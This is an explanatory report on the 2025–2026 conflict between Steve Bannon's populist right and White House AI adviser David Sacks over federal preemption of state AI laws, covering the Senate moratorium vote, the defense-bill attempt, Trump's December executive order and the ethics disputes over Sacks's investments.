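# Steve Bannon and the populist right against David Sacks over AI policy

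## Who are Steve Bannon and David Sacks, and which camps did they speak for?

Steve Bannon and David Sacks both support President Donald Trump, but they spent 2025 on opposite sides of an argument about artificial intelligence. Bannon, once Trump's White House chief strategist, hosts a political programme called *War Room*. Sacks, a technology investor, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026, a post commonly called "AI czar". They disagreed most over whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws. Sacks wanted a single set of federal rules. Bannon thought the plan would free AI companies from the only rules they faced, and he accused Sacks of serving Silicon Valley from inside the White House.

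Steve Bannon spoke for the populist right and David Sacks for the tech right, two wings of Trump's coalition. The populist right puts workers, families and national identity ahead of business interests. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want light regulation and fast technological progress. Both wings had backed Trump in 2024 and expected something in return.

### Bannon and War Room

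Bannon was a naval officer, a Goldman Sachs banker and the head of the right-wing website Breitbart News before he took over Trump's presidential campaign in 2016. He then served as chief strategist for seven months in 2017, until Trump fired him. He has held no government post since, and in 2024 he spent four months in prison for defying a subpoena from Congress.

Instead, he has the programme, which he started in 2019. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, an interview from the week before Trump's second inauguration, reported that it ran 22 hours a week: four hours every weekday and two on Saturday. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the usual name for Trump's movement.) Bannon said that he wanted no job in the new administration and that Trump watches the show.

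Bannon tells his audience to put pressure on Congress. In October 2023, when the Republican congressman Jim Jordan was trying to become Speaker of the House, Bannon read out the number of the House switchboard on air, according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon to Jim Jordan*. Six months later, when he wanted Speaker Mike Johnson removed, he told listeners to call their congressman's local office, as Media Matters' *Steve Bannon tells listeners to call their representatives* records. Media Matters is a left-leaning monitor of conservative media, but Bannon describes the method in much the same way. He told Inskeep that calling your congressman is one way a person stops being "some nameless person in the crowd". The War Room website also has a menu headed "Get Active!".

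In both episodes the pressure fell on Republicans, who have more reason than Democrats to fear Bannon's listeners. Some Republicans choose to work with him instead. While Bannon was in prison, lawmakers filled in as hosts of War Room, and Columbia Journalism Review described Matt Gaetz, then a Florida congressman, courting the show's roughly one million followers on the video site Rumble. It is unclear how many of those followers ever call lawmakers.

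### Sacks and the post of AI czar

Sacks was born in South Africa and made his name at PayPal, the online payments company, alongside Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. He later founded the workplace network Yammer, sold it to Microsoft, and started his own venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He too has a podcast, *All-In*. AFP's *David Sacks* (2025) traces it to the pandemic, when Sacks and some friends began it to talk business and complain about Democrats in government. The podcast grew into a business with conferences and its own tequila. Sacks kept co-hosting it while he worked at the White House.

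Trump announced Sacks's appointment to the newly created job in December 2024, six months after Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that he would be a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep private work and serve at most 130 days a year. He would have to stand aside from matters that could affect his holdings, a rule that later caused a good deal of trouble.

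Despite being called a "czar", Sacks could plan, review and recommend, but could not issue regulations or cancel state laws. Trump's first AI order of the term, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that January, directed the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (Sacks's formal title) to write an AI action plan within 180 days, jointly with the president's science and national security advisers. The three were also to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked. If they found a policy that stood in the way of American "AI dominance", the head of the agency concerned was to suspend, revise or rescind it, within the law.

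In December 2025, Trump issued an order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the states, and told Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios to recommend legislation to Congress. An earlier draft would have given Sacks "immense influence" over AI policy, according to *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), a report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies.

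Sacks was more important than these formal limits suggest, because an adviser's power comes mostly from access to the president. AFP reported that when Congress twice declined to block state AI laws, Sacks took the case directly to the president, who signed an order.

### The earlier quarrel over skilled immigration

The two wings were fighting before Sacks took office. In December 2024 Trump named Sriram Krishnan, an investor, as an adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, found a post in which Krishnan had called for an end to country caps on green cards, the permits for permanent residence. US law allows no country more than 7 percent of a year's green cards, so applicants from India face a very long wait. Loomer read the post as a plan to give American jobs to foreigners. She also said the technology executives around Trump were there to enrich themselves (Fortune, 2024).

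Sacks defended Krishnan and called the campaign against him "a baseless witch hunt". The Hill's *MAGA civil war erupts between Musk, critics over H-1B visas* quotes Sacks explaining that Krishnan wanted to remove the cap for each country but keep an overall limit. By then the argument had spread to the H-1B visa, which lets employers bring in skilled foreign workers, mostly for computing jobs. Congress allows 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Musk said that the country was desperately short of engineers and promised to "go to war" for the programme. Bannon called Musk "evil". Trump supported the visas.

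Bannon, who did not think the quarrel was really about visas, told Inskeep that it was "a fundamental chasm" and that the "oligarchs" of Silicon Valley did not believe in self-government. He called their outlook "techno-feudalism". R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI* mentions Republicans with an older grievance, who had never forgiven technology executives for throwing Trump off their platforms.

So when the AI fight began, Bannon and the Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had also criticised the visas, already distrusted the people on the other side. That distrust explains some of the hostility. It explains much less about the governors and state legislators who joined them later, because they had their own laws to protect.

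### What preemption means

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. For example, Texas bans developing or distributing AI systems that produce deepfake (realistic but fabricated) child pornography. If Congress barred states from enforcing AI laws, Texas could no longer enforce this ban, even though its legislature had not repealed it. A real statute might make an exception for such a law.

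In the summer of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on states making or enforcing their own AI laws. Texas had just passed a measure to protect children, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she believed the moratorium would undo it. The Texas legislature would not meet again for two years.

Still, the companies had a reasonable complaint. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, most of them about deepfakes or disclosing how AI models work, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). A company whose chatbot is available in every state must either build different versions or apply the strictest rule everywhere, and it must pay lawyers to work out which rule that is. Google can afford this more easily than a company of ten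 people. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," wrote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, though Google and OpenAI lobbied for preemption too. Supporters also argued that delays caused by the patchwork would help China.

Sacks said that the country needed "a single federal or national framework". His opponents replied that no such framework existed. Congress had passed a few narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act against non-consensual deepfakes, but no general AI law. If it overrode state laws before passing one, most of what those laws covered would be unregulated. Michael Lind, a columnist writing in UnHerd (2025), accepted that preemption "might make sense" alongside a comprehensive federal system, but objected that the administration was not working on one. Bannon made the point by saying that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill takes ten times more regulation than AI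 does.

Many people on both sides could accept one good federal law. They disagreed mainly about whether the states should give up their powers before Congress had written it, and whether Sacks and his friends should be the ones drafting it.

### Who stood with Sacks

Krishnan worked under Sacks in the White House. He had come from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, and critics often raised the connection. Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after the Biden administration tried to regulate the big technology companies. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, Andreessen and Horowitz later put $25 million each into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on elections). Gage says these donors believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects companies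 that are already big and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' laws.

Their firm also invests in AI companies, so their financial interests matched their convictions, but that doesn't mean the convictions were fake. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes people who believe that the United States is in a cold war with China over AI, and that any hesitation could decide the century in China's favor.

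In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was the moratorium's strongest backer, and Woolf counts him among the political friends of Silicon Valley's libertarians. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, looked for a must-pass bill to attach preemption to. Free-market analysts argued from principle, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about a growing group of conservatives "fundamentally suspicious of the benefits of technological innovation".

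### Who stood against him

The opponents were a much more mixed group. Joe Allen, who covers AI on War Room and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism, objects on religious grounds. He considers building something greater than the human mind among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake, and wants the states to slow AI companies down in any way they can. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, had appeared on War Room to attack the prosecutions of Trump, as Media Matters noted in 2024. He had earlier founded a group to campaign against the big technology companies, and he extended that campaign to AI.

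Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri shares the hostility to Big Tech and also fears China. He wants to keep American chips and AI technology from China, and he thought the moratorium idea had survived because of "what money can do". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, bases its position on the welfare of children. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology work, said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Trump's main AI adviser was a Big Tech representative at odds with the base.

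Others wanted to protect the power of the states. Greene voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium, then said she had not known it was there and called it a violation of state rights. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders, praising Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but refusing to give up their power to protect their citizens. Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted his state to have its own AI rules.

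Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee does not fit neatly into either camp. She speaks for children and for the musicians, writers and inventors whose work AI might copy or replace, but she has also proposed a single national standard for AI, with protections for those groups.

Preemption was one of the few issues on which these Republicans had allies on the left, including Democrats such as Senator Ed Markey and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the independent senator Bernie Sanders, and union leaders. AI safety groups also joined, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance told Woolf that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns: immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a teenager's mental illness, and long-term threats to human existence.

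### Four coalitions, and the claim to speak for the base

Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, sorted the right into four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. Mitchell is the White House correspondent for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible, and in Mitchell's account they include Sacks, Musk and Andreessen. (In this dispute, mostly critics use the word "accelerationist".) The populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. Bannon, speaking for them, argued that AI was keeping people in their twenties from getting their first jobs and losing Trump their support. The pro-family coalition worries about children and human dignity, and the national security coalition worries about China getting American technology.

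The day the article came out, Mitchell went on War Room to explain it. Mitchell told Bannon that three of the coalitions were united against the accelerationists, Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*.

The division into two camps is a little too neat. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told Mitchell that the country must hold Big Tech to account without regulating so heavily that it loses to China. The warning about overregulation is close to Sacks's own position. Mitchell's article also includes little from the accelerationist side. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to Mitchell, and no named accelerationist gave an interview.

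The same caution applies to Tim Estes's claim in the article that the three coalitions opposed to the accelerationists represent "the vast majority of the base, 80% plus". Estes, who founded AngelQ, a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, cited no poll for this estimate and belongs to the side whose size he was estimating. Lind, who is also a critic of preemption, cited a Pew survey from the summer of 2025 in which 50 percent of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That is well below 80 percent, and a person can worry about AI without having any view on state law.

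The administration's side disputed such claims too. When the activist group Humans First said that it represented the MAGA base, a source told Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. The source did not address what the voters think. Bannon did not claim the advantage in access. He told Mitchell that the accelerationists were, on paper, by far the strongest of the four.

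## How did the populists fight preemption in 2025, and did they win?

Opponents of preemption defeated it twice in Congress in 2025, in July and December. They then failed to stop Trump from signing an executive order against state AI laws. Bannon and his allies fought in all three rounds and claimed the July victory as their own. They deserve some of the credit for it, but how much depends on why one senator changed her mind within a day.

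### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. He put the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee the following April, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). Congress would use the moratorium to write one set of national rules.

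House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 940-page tax and spending bill. The provision barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" limiting or otherwise regulating AI systems in interstate commerce, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

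The House passed the bill in May by a single vote, which gave Greene a good deal of leverage. On 3 June she said that she had missed the moratorium provision and would vote against the whole bill if the Senate sent it back with the provision still in it.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws probably did not. Cruz therefore added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them, and denied that money to states that enforced AI laws. Mintz (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version in late June. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who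 now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him.

A state could refuse the new money and keep its laws, but if it took any, it also risked its share of the $42.5 billion already in the programme. Poor and rural states would have found the offer hardest to refuse. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar sums from BEAD, but that the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. Bannon later complained that Cruz had made red states choose between protecting their citizens and connecting them to the internet, and the figures support him on this point.

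By then the opposition extended well beyond War Room's audience. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* counted 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, who had asked Congress to drop the provision. Dozens of state attorneys general also wrote in opposition. Republicans could lose three senators and still pass the tax bill, but a week before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found at least four with reservations, including Blackburn and Hawley.

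### What Sacks did that summer

Sacks argued for the moratorium, but Cruz wrote the Senate version and led the fight for it. In June Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position" on X, and Bloomberg Government reported that he and Kratsios had also praised the idea in private. At an Amazon Web Services event, he told technology executives "to get organized and speak out on behalf of industry", according to CIO Dive. He complained there that 1,000 AI bills were going through state legislatures and blamed a "doomer cult".

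A lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that the provision came from Andreessen Horowitz more than from the biggest technology companies. Sacks was close to that firm's founders, but this is not evidence that he drafted anything. In the summer he was a prominent supporter of a bill that others had put forward.

### The night of the vote

On Sunday, 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. They cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt state laws that protect children online or protect a person's name, voice and likeness. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. With her support, the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to pass.

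According to Nguyen's July 2025 report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Mike Davis called Bannon at eight on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of War Room. Bannon had thought the matter settled, but Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original" and that they had to kill it.

The two men and their guests spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" and urging War Room listeners to call their senators. By Davis's own count, 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. If that is right, and if every contact went to a Republican, each of the 53 Republican senators heard from the show's audience about 170 times on average.

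Bannon also spoke to Blackburn directly. He says he told her that his audience supported her and she did not have to compromise. Around six in the evening, he announced on air that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she backed it. Blackburn confirmed Bannon's announcement two hours later. At nine she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor.

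Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, would win back Republicans with a public statement. Davis was calling the White House to ask for the opposite. Trump was rumoured to be speaking at 1 a.m., but he said nothing then or later that night. At about 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted against his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

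Nguyen takes the 52 Republican votes as a clear sign of populist strength. A sceptic might answer that this reads too much into a lopsided count, because most of those senators switched only when the moratorium was already lost and they had no reason to be on record defending it.

Those who doubt that the populists defeated the moratorium have the better case. Removing it took 51 votes, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. Hawley and Rand Paul had opposed the moratorium all along, so the two who made the difference were Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate who joined the amendment late in the evening.

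### Who deserves the credit?

Republican staffers and technology lobbyists who were tracking the votes told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the collapse. Van Beek, whose organisation had lobbied against the moratorium and might have claimed the win, said that it "basically went down the way" the two men described. Bannon also knew of Blackburn's decision before almost anyone else, which proves that he was in touch with her but not that he persuaded her.

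Blackburn's office disputes that he did, and there is another explanation for her change of mind. Late on Sunday the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, published an analysis concluding that the compromise's exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. A new requirement that state laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI would also invite lawsuits. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while War Room was on air. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and argues that Blackburn left the deal once she learned that it did not do what she thought.

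Her own statement fits both accounts. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her as saying that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The faulty exemptions were meant for children and creators. Davis had focused on conservatives, telling Bannon a week earlier that the moratorium gave Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives", according to Axios (2025). Other groups on the right had made the same complaint, so the similarity is only suggestive.

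Most likely the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave, and Bannon and Davis made it safer for her to do so. Trump's silence may have mattered as much as either, but the only evidence that Davis caused it is his own account of his calls.

Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", referring to the first battles of the American Revolution. He said he did not oppose AI, only "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people": Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sacks. He included Amodei even though Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium. Sacks was the only one of the four then in government, but Bannon directed his harshest insults that week at Cruz.

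### The defense bill

By November the populists' main target was Sacks, who this time was leading the push for preemption. He and Scalise were pressing Congress to put it into the NDAA, the annual defense policy bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 18 November Trump publicly joined the push, calling for "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to "put it in" the NDAA or pass a separate bill, as The New American's *Trump Eyes National AI Rules Overriding State Authority* reported.

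The NDAA is a must-pass bill, but adding preemption to it was harder than adding it to the budget bill. Republicans could pass the budget alone, while the NDAA required Democrats on the Armed Services Committees to agree to the wording, and the preemption proposal still had no federal rules attached. In early December, House Republican leaders confirmed that the final text left preemption out. Scalise said the defense bill was not the "best place" for it and that Republicans would look for another, Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*.

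The populists' contribution to this second defeat of preemption is harder to measure. They kept Republicans divided, but there was no vote on the question, and Democrats could have blocked the language on their own. Sacks's side may also have hurt its own chances. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that experienced lobbyists at Google and Microsoft knew what was possible in Washington, while Sacks and Andreessen would not "give an inch". His comment appears in Nguyen's Verge report of 5 December, which the Institute for Family Studies reposted. Somebody also leaked a draft executive order during the negotiations.

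### The leaked draft

The draft, dated 19 November and titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", gave Trump a way to act against state AI laws without Congress. He was due to sign it that Friday, according to Nguyen's *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, another report for The Verge.

Readers in Washington quickly noticed how often the draft mentioned Sacks's White House post. According to *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the draft, the attorney general and the commerce secretary had to consult Sacks and three other White House advisers, while the heads of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to consult only him. He would also help write a bill for Congress. The two paragraphs on withholding money from states did not mention him, so Nguyen was close to right but slightly too broad in writing that every agency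 punishing the states would have to consult him.

Sacks would have had no formal veto, because the draft required consulting him but not getting his approval. But he would have had a role in nearly every decision, while the draft left out several agencies with technical expertise, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A technology adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong, but that the draft was "definitely a consolidation" of Sacks's power.

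Bannon devoted part of his Friday show to the draft. Democrats protested it, and some Republicans were preparing to do the same. Trump did not sign it that day, and the following week he instead signed an uncontroversial order on AI in the national laboratories.

### The counter-drafts

The order stayed on hold until the NDAA attempt failed. When word spread in early December that it was under consideration again, War Room tried to repeat its summer campaign. Joe Allen warned on air that Trump would "incur the outrage of everyone who believed in him" if he signed. But the method worked better on Congress, where callers in July could press many senators and needed only four Republicans. The order was Trump's decision alone, and he had already said publicly what he wanted.

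So that week some conservatives sent the White House two alternatives to the order, written with some help from AI and family-policy groups on the right, as Axios reported in *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). People involved called the effort a "family intervention".

One draft would have made "human flourishing" the main goal of national AI policy, and defined it to include middle-class prosperity, family health and national security. It would also have given the states a role through a working group that the National Governors Association would help chair. The other draft would have opposed only "woke" state laws, those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported both approaches and called it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a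 few bad apples".

Trump adopted neither. On 11 December he signed an executive order that sought American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Bannon texted Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*). The second defeat in Congress was certainly Sacks's, but the first was more Cruz's than his.

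### What Trump signed

The signed text, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the structure of the November draft. Most changes were small, except those to the legislative recommendation.

| Part of the order | What officials had to do | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Within 30 days, the attorney general sets up a team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | The team targets laws that conflict with the order's policy, where the draft covered state AI laws in general |
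| Review of state laws | Within 90 days, the commerce secretary publishes a list of "onerous" laws | The secretary may also list state laws that promote innovation |
| Broadband money | The Commerce Department bars states with listed laws from BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows | Almost none |
| Other grants | Agencies assess whether they may require states not to pass or enforce conflicting laws as a condition of discretionary grants | Agencies must consult Sacks |
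| Federal standards | The FCC considers a national disclosure standard, and the FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state law | None |
| Legislative recommendation | Sacks and Kratsios prepare a bill that overrides conflicting state laws | Kratsios replaces the White House's head of legislative affairs, and the bill must spare some state laws |

The main concession, shown in the last row, was that the recommendation could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Trump also dropped a passage attacking California's AI safety law and added a promise that the national framework would protect children and respect copyright.

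Governors and populists had asked for these things, but it is unclear who obtained them. The White House had asked several Republican governors for comments, and Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, attributes the delay to opposition from many in Congress. The exceptions applied only to the bill that Sacks and Kratsios would recommend, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. This gap led to another quarrel. After weeks of complaints about Sacks's influence, the final order gave him one more consulting role than the draft had.

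### Why the order could not cancel a state law

Preempting a state law takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to issue. An executive order instructs federal officials. Trump could tell the attorney general to sue California, but California's law would stay in force unless a court struck it down. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* made this point about the November draft, which did not itself "preempt or invalidate any state AI law". The same is true of the order Trump signed.

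The order therefore depended on other powers, all of them open to challenge. In court, the task force could argue that a state law unduly restricts commerce between states, which the Constitution forbids even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Andreessen Horowitz had published a similar argument in September, as Transformer noted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Judges have used this doctrine to strike down state health and safety laws, but Morrison Foerster was unsure how many AI laws it would invalidate.

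The FCC's chairman had suggested using a statute that stops states from blocking telecommunications services. But to apply it, the commission would have to show that a state rule about AI models effectively prevents someone from providing such a service.

Withholding money looked more promising, but the Supreme Court limits that too. A condition on federal funds must relate to the purpose of the funds. In 1987 the court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money if its drinking age was below 21, because the condition concerned road safety. The connection between a deepfake law and laying broadband cable is less obvious. A condition must also leave the state a real choice. In 2012 the court called a threat to withhold all of a state's money for Medicaid, which pays for health care for the poor, a "gun to the head" and ruled that Congress could not make it.

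Congress had written the conditions in those two cases. Here the executive branch was adding its own, and it must stay within the statute that created the programme. Trump's first administration had tried something similar with cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether it was legal.

Morrison Foerster advised AI companies to keep complying with state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the threat to influence states more than the lawsuits would. He told Nguyen in November that the most effective part of such an order would be its "chilling effect on state legislation", because a state that sued for its money might win but wait a long time to be paid.

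## What did the populists accuse Sacks of, and how did he answer?

Bannon and his allies accused Sacks of wanting to free AI companies from the law, serving Silicon Valley while he still had money in it, rushing a dangerous technology forward, and betraying Trump's voters. Sacks gave his fullest reply in a post on X on 8 December 2025, three days before Trump signed the December order. The post argued for "One Rulebook" for AI and dealt mostly with the first charge. He and his spokeswoman answered the others in interviews, podcasts and statements to the press.

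### "AI amnesty" and the four Cs

The populists used "amnesty" to mean that companies would escape state rules while no federal rules existed, rather than in its usual sense of forgiving past offences. The summer moratorium fits that description well. For example, it would have blocked a Utah law that stops mental-health chatbots from advertising to their users, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.

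Sacks denied that he was proposing an amnesty or a moratorium and said the question was one of jurisdiction. If a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks, "that is clearly interstate commerce", he wrote in the post, which the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted at length. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so Sacks was right that Congress could write the rules. Most of his critics accepted that but complained that Congress hadn't written any.

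He also appealed to conservatives. Republican states could do little to protect their residents from biased AI, he argued, because "Blue States like California" had more power over the market. He attacked state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" and said such "ideological meddling" had produced a "black George Washington", an image made by Google's Gemini. (Google released that version of Gemini before Colorado passed its discrimination law, so the law can't have caused the image.) Without a single rulebook, he warned, companies might have to build "50 different AI models for 50 different states", according to extracts published on Webull, a trading platform.

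He then addressed what he called the four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He said states could go on protecting children and deciding about local AI infrastructure such as data centres. Copyright was already a federal matter, and he argued that Washington could prevent censorship better than the states could. He added a fifth C, competitiveness.

South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* lists Mike Davis's own four Cs as children, conservatives, communities and creators. His list looks almost the same as Sacks's, but Davis wanted to protect conservatives from technology companies, while Sacks mainly wanted to protect AI models from Democratic states.

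The opening section of the December order, as published in the Federal Register, lists the four Cs only as aims for a future law: protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting copyright and safeguarding communities. The exceptions for child safety and data centres are in section 8, which covers only the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend. Sections 3 to 5, on the lawsuits, the list of "onerous" laws and the federal money, contain no exceptions.

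Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, thought Sacks was hiding this. In the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, Mock wrote that Sacks seemed to be "deliberately pushing misinformation" to Republican governors by telling them the order spared child-safety laws. Mock cited conversations with governors' offices but did not name the offices. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* gave supporters the same warning about section 8 and asked them to write to the attorney general and the commerce secretary.

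Pfefferkorn, who called the order's attack on the states "abhorrent", took the opposite view in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Pfefferkorn agreed that the exceptions formally apply only to the proposal for Congress, but predicted that officials would follow them in the lawsuits too. Pfefferkorn argued that the government had too few lawyers to challenge every state AI law, that most state laws on AI-generated abuse images punish the people who make the images rather than the AI companies, and that suing a state for protecting children would be political madness.

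Mock is right about what the order permits, and Pfefferkorn is probably right about how officials would want to use it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Sacks called Colorado's discrimination law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York. Still, a governor who heard only that child safety was "covered" would have gotten the wrong idea. In February 2026, the White House also opposed an AI transparency bill in Utah, a Republican-led state, according to Mintz (2026).

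The populists overstated their case too when they said AI companies would answer to no one. As Mock pointed out, an executive order cannot change state product liability law, and families were already suing OpenAI and Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the deaths of relatives. Sacks said preemption would not touch "generally applicable" state laws, which bind everyone, not just AI companies. That exception would be large if courts read it broadly, but nobody knows whether they would. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) found no case that did much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI.

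The amnesty charge is therefore strong against the moratorium and the attempt to amend the defense bill, which included no federal rules. It is weaker against the December order, which left every state law in force until a court ruled otherwise.

### Sacks's investments and his ethics waivers

On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*. Five reporters had counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, held directly or through Craft Ventures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI.

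The second number depends on what counts as a tie. The White House had classified only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. It listed the other 438 as software or hardware makers, but the reporters counted them because they advertised AI products or, in 41 cases, had AI in their names. The White House listed Palantir, the data analysis company, as "software as a service", though Palantir's website offers "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision". By 2025 many software companies had added AI to their advertising, so the reporters' test was broad. But the White House conceded that many of these companies would probably use AI in their main business later, so its own test looks too narrow.

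Sacks could keep the investments because he had two ethics waivers. A federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances, unless the government certifies that the interest is too small to influence them. White House counsel David Warrington signed the first waiver on 5 March 2025. It covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted in The Lever), so Sacks could work on rules for the whole crypto industry while invested in it. The White House posted the second waiver, for AI, in June. Axios (2025) reported that month that he was selling his holdings in companies such as Meta and xAI.

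Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in crypto, and the White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99 percent of his holdings in companies that might pose a conflict. His public filings don't list the value of what remained or the dates of the sales. The public could not check the claims in the crypto waiver because his full financial disclosure form was not available, according to a letter to the government's ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee.

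Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who specialises in government ethics, had called the crypto waiver "graft", according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. In December, in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, she called both waivers "sham ethics waivers". She said they lacked serious analysis and worked "like a presidential pardon in advance", because they promised not to prosecute Sacks for conduct that would normally break the law.

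Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that "this conflict of interest narrative is false". She said that he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks made the same points on *All-In*. He had also hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting. His best defence is the ethics office's approval, though Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver.

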